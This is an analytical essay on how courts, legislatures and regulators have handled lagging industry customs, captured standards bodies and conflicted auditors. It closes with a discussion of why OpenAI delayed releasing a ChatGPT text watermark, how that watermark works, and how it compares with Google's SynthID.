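In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight on the 8th, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge behind each tug sank.

The weather bureau broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Breakwater that afternoon, and at least three of their masters had heard the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard it. Both tugs carried radios, but these were the masters' own and neither worked.

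The tug owner's best defence was that only one line supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts therefore had to decide for themselves what care required. A radio cost little and worked reliably if maintained, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could do little once a storm arrived.

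The ruling is less bold than its reputation suggests. Hand added that the trade had no real custom to overrule, because some tugs had radios and others did not. The trial judge had even called the use of radios almost universal, according to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*. Because the lost barges also leaked and their pumps failed, the tug owner paid only half their value, though it shared liability for the coal.

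Radios took no work from anyone, so fear of losing income cannot explain why the tugs lacked them. But the tug owner would have had to pay for them, while much of the benefit would have gone to the owners of the barges and the coal. Hand's ruling shifted part of the loss onto the company that could most easily have prevented it. Supporters of liability for AI developers could use his reasoning against a company that skipped a cheap precaution because its competitors also skipped it.

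It is hard to tell whether the ruling led any tug owners to install radios. Radios were cheap and already spreading, so many owners would probably have bought them anyway.

### An eye test for a patient aged 32

Barbara Helling consulted the eye specialists Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin in 1959 because she was short-sighted, and they fitted her with contact lenses. She came back several times with irritated eyes. In October 1968 Carey measured the pressure inside her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

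Experts for both sides agreed that eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The disease affected about one in 25,000 people of that age, compared with 2 or 3 per cent of older people. The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal, but the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled against them. In *Helling v. Carey*, Hunter (1974) wrote for the majority and quoted Hand's words about lagging trades. He held that the test was so simple, cheap and harmless that omitting it was negligent, whatever other specialists did. The court left a jury to decide only how much the doctors should pay.

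Hunter also wrote that the test involved no judgement and would certainly detect the disease. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, reported that specialists disagreed. People can have high eye pressure without glaucoma and glaucoma without high eye pressure, and the instrument sometimes scratched the eye.

The court also did not work out what its rule would cost. Suppose a test costs $5 and 2 per cent of healthy young patients have high eye pressure. Testing 25,000 people would cost $125,000, find about one case and send about 500 healthy people for further tests. Doctors would also have to repeat the test every few years, since a patient with normal pressure at 20 might develop glaucoma at 30. Routine testing may still be worth doing to save someone's sight, but that is not obvious.

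Three justices agreed that Helling should win but disagreed with the reasoning. Justice Utter wrote that it seemed illogical for judges without medical training to call the doctors careless for following their profession's practice. He thought the decision came close to strict liability, under which a person pays for harm without being at fault.

State legislators tried to undo the decision the next year. Their statute requires patients to prove that a doctor failed to use the "skill, care and learning possessed by other persons in the same profession". Peizer thought this largely removed doctors' fears, such as having to order every cheap test for every patient. But the statute refers to the skill doctors possess, which may differ from what they usually do, so patients could still argue that a skilful doctor would have departed from custom.

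The eye specialists protected no income by withholding the test, and might have earned more by giving it. They left it out because the disease was rare in young people. The court overruled a custom that had a reasonable medical explanation, without evidence that routinely testing young patients did more good than harm.

### Why doctors can usually rely on custom

*Helling* was unusual because American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do. Peizer's main justification for this is that judges and jurors do not know enough medicine to set a better standard, and the mistakes in *Helling* support him. He also suggests that courts trusted medical customs because they assumed that doctors, unlike tug owners, acted out of concern for patients rather than for profit. Mammography software, which became customary while it earned American clinics a fee, is a counterexample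 to that assumption.

Even under the traditional rule, a doctor who followed custom can lose a negligence case if medical experts testify that the custom is inadequate. A doctor can also lose if the mistake is one that anyone would recognize, such as leaving a surgical sponge inside a patient.

Judging doctors by customary practice can penalise the first doctor to rely on a better machine. Suppose the customary method misses 26 of every 100 cancers and a new machine misses 20. A doctor who uses the customary method competently has a good defence if any of those 26 patients sues. A doctor who relies on the machine cannot defend the choice by pointing to custom, so all 20 patients have a possible claim. They would still have to prove that the customary method would have found their cancer, and the doctor could call experts to defend the machine. But a lawsuit is costly and unpleasant even for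 a doctor who wins, so each doctor is safer waiting for others to go first, and the custom never changes if they all wait.

A professional body can end the wait by writing a new standard, as American anaesthetists did for monitoring. But the profession decides when to write one. Anaesthetists had much less reason to write a standard that protected hospitals using Sedasys.

### A letter planned over dinner

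People who control a standard can also use it to keep a competitor out. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body, publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to a newcomer, Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay.

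John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at a boiler insurance company. ASME's own lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that the two men met over dinner at a hotel and discussed how to get a ruling from ASME that would hurt Hydrolevel. They then helped write a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get the answer no.

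ASME's staff followed normal procedure and forwarded the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply to his own question. ASME sent the reply on its own stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. Hydrolevel complained in 1972, but by then James had become chairman of the subcommittee, and ASME stood by its reply.

The scheme came to light only in 1975, when James testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it sold all its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurance company for $75,000, which left ASME as the only defendant.

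In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982, text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held ASME liable even though James and Hardin had not acted for its benefit. It reasoned that customers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse. The three dissenting justices pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and worried that it might stop answering them.

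After Hydrolevel sued, ASME kept answering technical questions about its codes and began publishing all the written ones with its answers. In a few cases this led it to find and correct mistakes. This is good evidence that a lawsuit changed how a standards body worked. The case did not establish that Hydrolevel had the better device, because the Supreme Court never had to decide whether a time delay was safe.

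### A packed vote on plastic pipe

Steel manufacturers kept a competitor out of another code by recruiting voters. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. The manufacturer Indian Head proposed adding plastic conduit, which it said was cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

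Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and others in the steel business recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife. The steel group spent more than $100,000 and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have passed by 390 to 164. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group, though it had got around the rules, had not broken them.

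Scientists had reason to fear that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed the conduit was unsafe. The jury still held Allied liable for subverting the association's procedure and awarded $3.8 million, which the law tripled to $11.4 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict on the ground that companies may join together to influence legislation, but an appeals court reinstated it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

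This approach avoids much of the need to sort out mixed motives. The jury did not have to decide how much Allied worried about sales and how much about smoke, because packing the meeting was wrong either way. Allied could still present scientific evidence to the association or lobby governments directly.

The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, before the final ruling. The lawsuit or better evidence about the fumes may have encouraged these changes. EC&M's *NEC Survives ANSI Appeal* describes a later dispute in which the association defended its right to police how it develops standards "as the antitrust laws require". An Allied employee appealed in that dispute, this time on the product's technical merits.

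### The dentists and the whitening kiosks

Licensing boards are harder to sue, because federal antitrust law generally does not apply to a state that chooses to restrict competition. North Carolina's dental board is a state agency, but six of its eight members must be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. In the 1990s the state's dentists began whitening teeth. By 2003 people without dental licences were offering the same service for less, some from kiosks in shopping malls.

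Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, though state law did not say that whitening counted as dentistry. The board also suggested that malls consider evicting the kiosks, and non-dentists stopped offering the service. According to the opinion on FindLaw, eight of the board's ten members during this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

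The Federal Trade Commission took action against the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners in 2010. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) that a board controlled by people who work in the trade is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not work in the trade.

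Doyle (2015) noted in *Supreme Court says 'open wide' to North Carolina teeth-whitening business* that the decision did not by itself strike down the restrictions on whitening. A state can still restrict competition if it adopts a clear policy of doing so and supervises the board, but people outside the trade would then have to take responsibility for the restriction. A medical board run by practising doctors would probably need the same supervision to reserve a sedation machine for anaesthetists without risking antitrust liability.

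### Texas lawyers and a program for writing wills

In Texas, a committee appointed by the state's Supreme Court enforces the ban on practising law without a licence. In the 1990s it had six lawyers and three lay members, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. In 1992 the committee won a ban on a printed guide to writing a will, Time's *A Legal Press in Texas* reports. It then sued the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that supplied wills and other legal forms with instructions for filling them in. Steven Gillers, a law professor, told Time that such programs threatened lawyers because so much of their work was routine.

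A federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, ruled in early 1999 that selling the program amounted to practising law, and banned its sale in Texas. The committee had also begun to investigate Nolo Press, another publisher of legal software, according to the House Research Organization's *HB 1507*. Within months of the ruling, state legislators changed the definition of practising law to exclude such software, as long as it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, lifted the ban in June because of the new statute (*The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, 1999).

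Unlike document review software, Quicken Family Lawyer had not been validated, and nobody seems to have compared its wills with lawyers' wills. The committee had some reason for concern, because a mistake in a will may not be discovered until the person who made it has died. But a ban would have prevented Texans from learning whether the program was good enough for simple wills. The new statute let them buy it, though the required warning included no information about its quality.

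### Slow victories and narrow rules

| Case | What started it | What ended it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The T.J. Hooper* | Barges sank, 1928 | Appeal ruling, 1932 | 4 |
| *Helling* | Diagnosis, 1968 | State Supreme Court ruling, 1974 | 5 |
| *Hydrolevel* | ASME's letter, 1971 | Supreme Court ruling, 1982 | 11 |
| *Allied Tube* | Packed vote, 1980 | Supreme Court ruling, 1988 | 8 |
| *North Carolina Dental* | First letters, 2006 | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 | 9 |
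| Quicken Family Lawyer | Ban on sales, 1999 | New statute, 1999 | Under 1 |

Small companies may not survive such delays, and Hydrolevel did not. Legislators acted much faster, both in Texas, where they protected a software publisher from lawyers, and in Washington, where they protected doctors from a ruling that favoured patients. A group that loses in court may therefore still win in the legislature if it is well organised, as professions usually are.

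Most disputes never reach a supreme court, so these cases cannot show how often such lawsuits succeed. The legal database Go Syfert counts 250 opinions that cite the Second Circuit's radio ruling, fewer than three a year since 1932. Many of these opinions do not condemn any custom. In 1996, for example, another federal appeals court cited the ruling while warning against concluding, without good reason, that boatbuilders had lagged behind. Peizer found only a few medical rulings that resembled *Helling*. These counts exclude out-of-court settlements and companies that changed their methods to avoid a lawsuit, so the law's influence may be larger than they suggest.

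Neither negligence nor antitrust suits would have helped much in the disputes over document review and sedation. A client who pays for slow document review loses money but suffers no accident, and a law firm that reads every document by hand does not stop others from using software. In *Hyles*, Judge Peck thought it too early to call a refusal to use TAR unreasonable, although Hand had said that courts need not wait for custom to change.

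Anaesthetists who urged the FDA to restrict propofol were petitioning the government. Antitrust law generally protects such petitions, even when the petitioners want to hurt a competitor. Johnson & Johnson might have had a case if anaesthetists at different hospitals had agreed to boycott Sedasys, but a single department that declined to cooperate would have been much harder to sue.

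## When the inspected firm pays the inspector: the Gujarat audit experiment

The steel companies in *Allied Tube* had to pack a meeting to get the decision they wanted. A company that hires its own inspector can get the result it wants more easily, by replacing an inspector who reports bad news.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a company's claims using non-public information. The company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports a violation may lose that client, and one with a reputation for leniency may gain others, so accurate auditing threatens the auditor's income. Financial audits, credit ratings and many food safety checks work this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that AI auditors' income no longer depend directly on the companies they audit.

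Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring the most polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

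The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. If a plant submitted no audit, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

Plants shopped around for cheap, favourable reports. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time), but plants paid $480 on average, and some reports sold for as little as $200. At those prices, auditors must have invented some readings. The board thought the reports were useless and did little with them, and manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits for that reason. In 2010 the court refused and told the board to stop letting the data "collect dust", according to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case.

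Auditors had two possible reasons for skipping the work and filing false reports. The fee did not cover the work, and an honest result might lose them the client. Doubt about the method cannot explain the false reports, because nobody doubted that the measurements worked.

### Four changes made together

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

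1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' closely. The more accurate half received $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

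More auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because auditors were paid so well under the new rules. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

### False reports before and after

The table is based on the researchers' estimates for all pollutants near the end of the second year.

| | Old rules | New rules |
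|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old rules, auditors placed 73 per cent of their readings for airborne particles between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low. Auditors probably still made up some readings under the new rules, since they placed 39 per cent in that range, against the colleges' 14 per cent.

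Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run more cleanly that day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. That might explain part of the gap under the old rules. But it would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, and it cannot easily explain why the gap shrank, since plants under the new rules also knew the auditor's schedule.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the two years, the same firm's readings were about 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

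### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The small fall in air pollution could easily be due to chance.

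The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. These plants risked the most from an accurate report. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when readings were below one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

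The estimate also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought these readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Most of the benefits would go to people living with the pollution, while plants would pay for the clean-up, which gave them a financial reason to prefer the old audits.

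### Which change made auditors honest

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show whether ending the plants' control over auditors' fees would have been enough. Testing every combination of the four would have required splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which would have been too small for reliable results.

Pay for accuracy was the only part of the new rules that started at a different time, at the beginning of the second year. Auditors then reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution at plants under the new rules, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. However, the researchers also used each auditor's first-year readings to explain how they would measure accuracy, and they reassigned plants to auditors, with more firms taking part. Either change could have contributed to the increase.

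Tentative evidence suggests that repeat measurements also helped. Auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. The risk of getting caught may therefore make auditors more honest even when the plants keep paying them.

Higher fees alone would probably have done little. Taking proper measurements added about $520 per plant to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only $420 higher than the average old one. An auditor who continued to invent readings could have kept the whole increase.

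Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. And if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

### The part the regulator left out

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's permission because the court had created the original audits. The changes took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee.

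The board did not adopt the repeat measurements. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still checking the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to measure again. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspected that the cause was a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

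Gujarat therefore adopted a different system from the one the trial validated. A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it can still try to bribe the one it gets. Without repeat measurements, the board has no good way to tell how often plants try this.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered Gujarat's system but still let plants certify their own compliance in 2019. Neither state had a body of auditors to reform, and companies could have challenged new requirements in court.

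In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. But an auditor's duties under the same rules include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines let companies choose their auditors or negotiate the price, the old conflict of interest could return.

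### Random auditors for Italian towns

Italy provides the best later evidence on choosing auditors at random. Italian mayors used to pick the professionals who audited their town's budget. A 2011 reform replaced this with random assignment, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had already switched with towns that had not yet switched.

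Before the reform, 57 per cent of auditors served a second term and 31 per cent lived in the town they audited. Afterwards, both figures fell to about 1 per cent. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent. Towns did not raise local property tax rates, but revenue from the tax rose by more than 20 per cent, mainly because they taxed property that had previously escaped it.

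The improvement was larger in towns whose previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment than in towns whose auditor had been in a second term and had less to gain from pleasing the mayor. This is suggestive evidence that the prospect of future income made auditors lenient. However, the study measured towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, and random assignment also broke up friendships and other local ties. Vannutelli also found larger effects with more expert auditors, so independence was not the only thing that mattered.

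The reform did not survive intact. In December 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Company accounts and credit ratings

American companies still hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not change this, but it ended more than 50 years of self-regulation by auditors, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms every year or every three years, depending on how many public companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, had also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but the Act did not require it.

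The inspections seem to have made investors trust company accounts more. They began to affect companies at different times, depending on each company's auditor and financial year, so researchers could compare companies before and after. *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* reports that markets reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once the inspections began, as they would if investors found the figures more believable. This is good evidence that oversight can help even when the client still pays the auditor, though investors' trust does not prove that the accounts became more accurate.

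Cohn (2026) reports better inspection results at the six largest audit firms (*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Meanwhile, in June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November the SEC approved an amended quality control standard that takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

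Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Fear of losing fees would more easily explain that pattern than a general difference in method.

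In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded rating agencies to charge for their work upfront. An agency paid in advance can give a low rating without losing that fee, but the issuer can still take its next bond to a competitor.

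## Marking AI-written text: OpenAI's unreleased watermark

By 2023 OpenAI had a working method for recognising text from ChatGPT. It left the method unused while Google marked text from its Gemini model. OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's answers only in late 2026, and only in the European Union, where a new law required it. An AI company that marks its text makes it easier to detect when its customers have used AI, and some of them may prefer a rival whose text nobody can trace.

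### How the pattern gets into the words

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and readers would hardly care which.

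With a watermark, the random number used to choose each word is calculated from a secret key and the few words before it. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation for each word of a text and count how often the choices match. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed an early watermarking scheme at OpenAI, explains that the detector doesn't need the user's question or the model's probabilities (Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*).

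Suppose, to simplify, that after every word the key sorts all possible next words into two equal groups, and the software slightly favours the first, so that 60 per cent of the words in marked text come from it. People don't know the groups, so about 50 per cent of their words fall into the first one by chance. The detector counts the words in a text that belong to the first group and reports a watermark if at most 1 per cent of unmarked texts would have a count that high.

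| Length in words | Average count, unmarked | Average count, marked | Count needed | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 19 | 7% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 63 | 31% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 224 | 95% |

The watermark is hard to detect in short texts because chance can easily produce a few extra matches. When a text is four times as long, the gap in matches between marked and unmarked text is also four times as large, but the variation due to chance only doubles.

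Real schemes can keep every word about as common, over many passages, as it would be without a watermark. In OpenAI's current version, the software prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's original ones, and the key selects which set to use at each step. The watermark depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. Only one word can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and sums, quotations and much computer code leave similarly little choice, so they carry little or no watermark.

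### The decision not to release it

Aaronson worked out his scheme in autumn 2022, and a colleague, Hendrik Kirchner, built and tested it. In summer 2023, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House to develop ways, such as watermarks, to tell users when content came from AI, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The promise was voluntary, and OpenAI released no text watermark.

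In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's watermarking tool had been ready for about a year and that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release* (2024). The tool was 99.9 per cent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, according to *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector*, a newsletter's summary of the same report.

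That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much text the tool needed and how often it wrongly flagged a person's writing. A tool that caught 999 of 1,000 ChatGPT essays would be useless if it also flagged half the essays people wrote themselves. But with long texts, a watermark can be detected reliably with very few false alarms. In the simplified scheme above, a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a million could still catch about 94 per cent of marked 1,000-word texts. The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore believable, though nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

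In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, which Willison (2024) quotes. But the Journal also reported that nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival did not.

Retellings often leave out the condition about a rival, but it matters. OpenAI learned what it might lose by going first, but little about what it would lose if every company had to mark its text. Even the loss from going first is uncertain, because people often don't do what they tell a survey, and using ChatGPT less could mean anything from cutting back slightly to leaving. If 30 per cent of users with average habits each cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by 6 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if they all left.

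Aaronson's account matches the survey. He writes that OpenAI's leaders decided against the watermark mostly because they feared customers would dislike it and leave for a competing model without one. He isn't neutral, since he wanted OpenAI to use his scheme. But he worked there at the time, and his account is the most direct evidence available that fear of losing income was the main reason.

### OpenAI's other reasons

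OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an update of 4 August, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) called the watermark "highly accurate" but "less robust" if someone translated a text or had another model reword it. OpenAI warned that marking could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people whose first language isn't English. It also noted that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when people check a lot of text. The company had put images and audio first because experts widely thought them riskier.

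Independent researchers agree that people can remove watermarks. Aaronson calls this the central technical drawback of schemes like his, and cites a theoretical result by Barak and colleagues that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be foolproof. CREATe, a British research centre on copyright, adds that ordinary rewriting and translation weaken watermarks, so they miss text even when nobody is trying to hide anything. OpenAI's newer watermark has the same weakness. In the company's tests, changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

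For images, however, OpenAI accepted a mark that could be removed. By May 2024 it was attaching signed information about origin to images from DALL·E 3, while acknowledging that people could strip it out. A mark that careful cheats can remove still identifies the output of people who don't try to remove it. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* sets a similar goal for watermarks, identifying most AI content from popular models, and accepts that they will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

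One concern about non-native writers is that a detector will accuse them of using AI when they wrote every word themselves. Researchers have found bias in classifiers, which look for a typical AI style rather than a watermark. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* calls such classifiers "prone to biases" and contrasts them with watermarking, which relies on a planted pattern instead of style. A watermark detector should therefore wrongly accuse non-native writers no more often than anyone else.

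OpenAI worried that non-native writers who do use AI would look like cheats. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has a model translate it into English would hand in marked text, because the model chose every English word. The detector would correctly flag the use of AI, but a teacher might wrongly conclude that the student had cheated. This is a good reason not to punish anyone based on a watermark alone, but a weaker reason not to have one, because teachers without a watermark may turn to classifiers with worse biases.

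At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million honest essays. OpenAI could partly address this objection by demanding stronger evidence before reporting a match, as in the one-in-a-million example, but it would then have to give up on detecting watermarks in short texts.

### Whether the method was proven

OpenAI's watermark could probably identify long passages of ordinary ChatGPT prose that nobody had edited, such as an essay a student pasted in unchanged. It could not reliably catch a determined cheat or a professional propagandist. A missing watermark could also never show that a person had written a text, because the text might come from a different model.

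Calling the watermark a validated method for schools would also require comparing it with what teachers already had, which was their own judgement and classifiers. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that OpenAI shelved its own classifier in 2023 for low accuracy, but independent ones such as Pangram have improved, and Aaronson now sends colleagues to Pangram. A fair test would run the watermark detector and a classifier on the same essays, some of them edited, and count the mistakes. OpenAI published no such test in 2024, and nobody else could run one because only OpenAI could put its watermark into ChatGPT's text. OpenAI could therefore cite doubts about the watermark that outsiders had no way to resolve.

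### Google's test on live users

Google developed its own watermark, SynthID-Text, and described it in Nature in October 2024. To choose each word, the model draws several candidates according to its usual probabilities. A secret key gives each candidate a set of scores, and the candidates compete in pairs over several rounds until one is left. The chosen words tend to have high scores, which the detector can look for later.

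*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with everyone else's. Across nearly 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference in the ratings. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

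This is strong evidence that a watermark need not make a chatbot's writing worse, but it doesn't test OpenAI's fear. The Gemini users were rating answers, whereas the customers in OpenAI's survey were reacting to the idea of marked text. Google also restricted who could use its detector, so Gemini users were unlikely to be exposed. Aaronson calls the decision to mark Gemini's text admirable but says the restriction made the watermark of limited use to academics trying to catch cheating.

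Google's example weakens OpenAI's technical excuses. SynthID-Text also fails when someone rewrites or translates a text, but Google used it anyway. This may be because Google earned most of its money from advertising, so annoying some chatbot users put less of its revenue at risk, while OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT subscriptions. Google had also found a low-risk approach, which was to mark the text and keep the detector mostly to itself. OpenAI could have done the same in 2024. Its decision not to suggests that it either worried about bad publicity from the watermark itself or saw little point in a mark that few people could check.

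### Three companies in 2026

OpenAI announced a new text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. In ChatGPT, it marks text only in the EU. Business customers who build products on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations".

The company's test results fit that description. With the false alarm rate set at 1 per cent, the detector caught about 80 per cent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95 per cent of those twice as long, Rijo reports. It did much worse on mathematics. In a separate test of the EU's 24 official languages, detection ranged from 42.2 per cent for Romanian to 69.0 per cent for Spanish, according to OpenAI. The company can strengthen the watermark where detection is poor.

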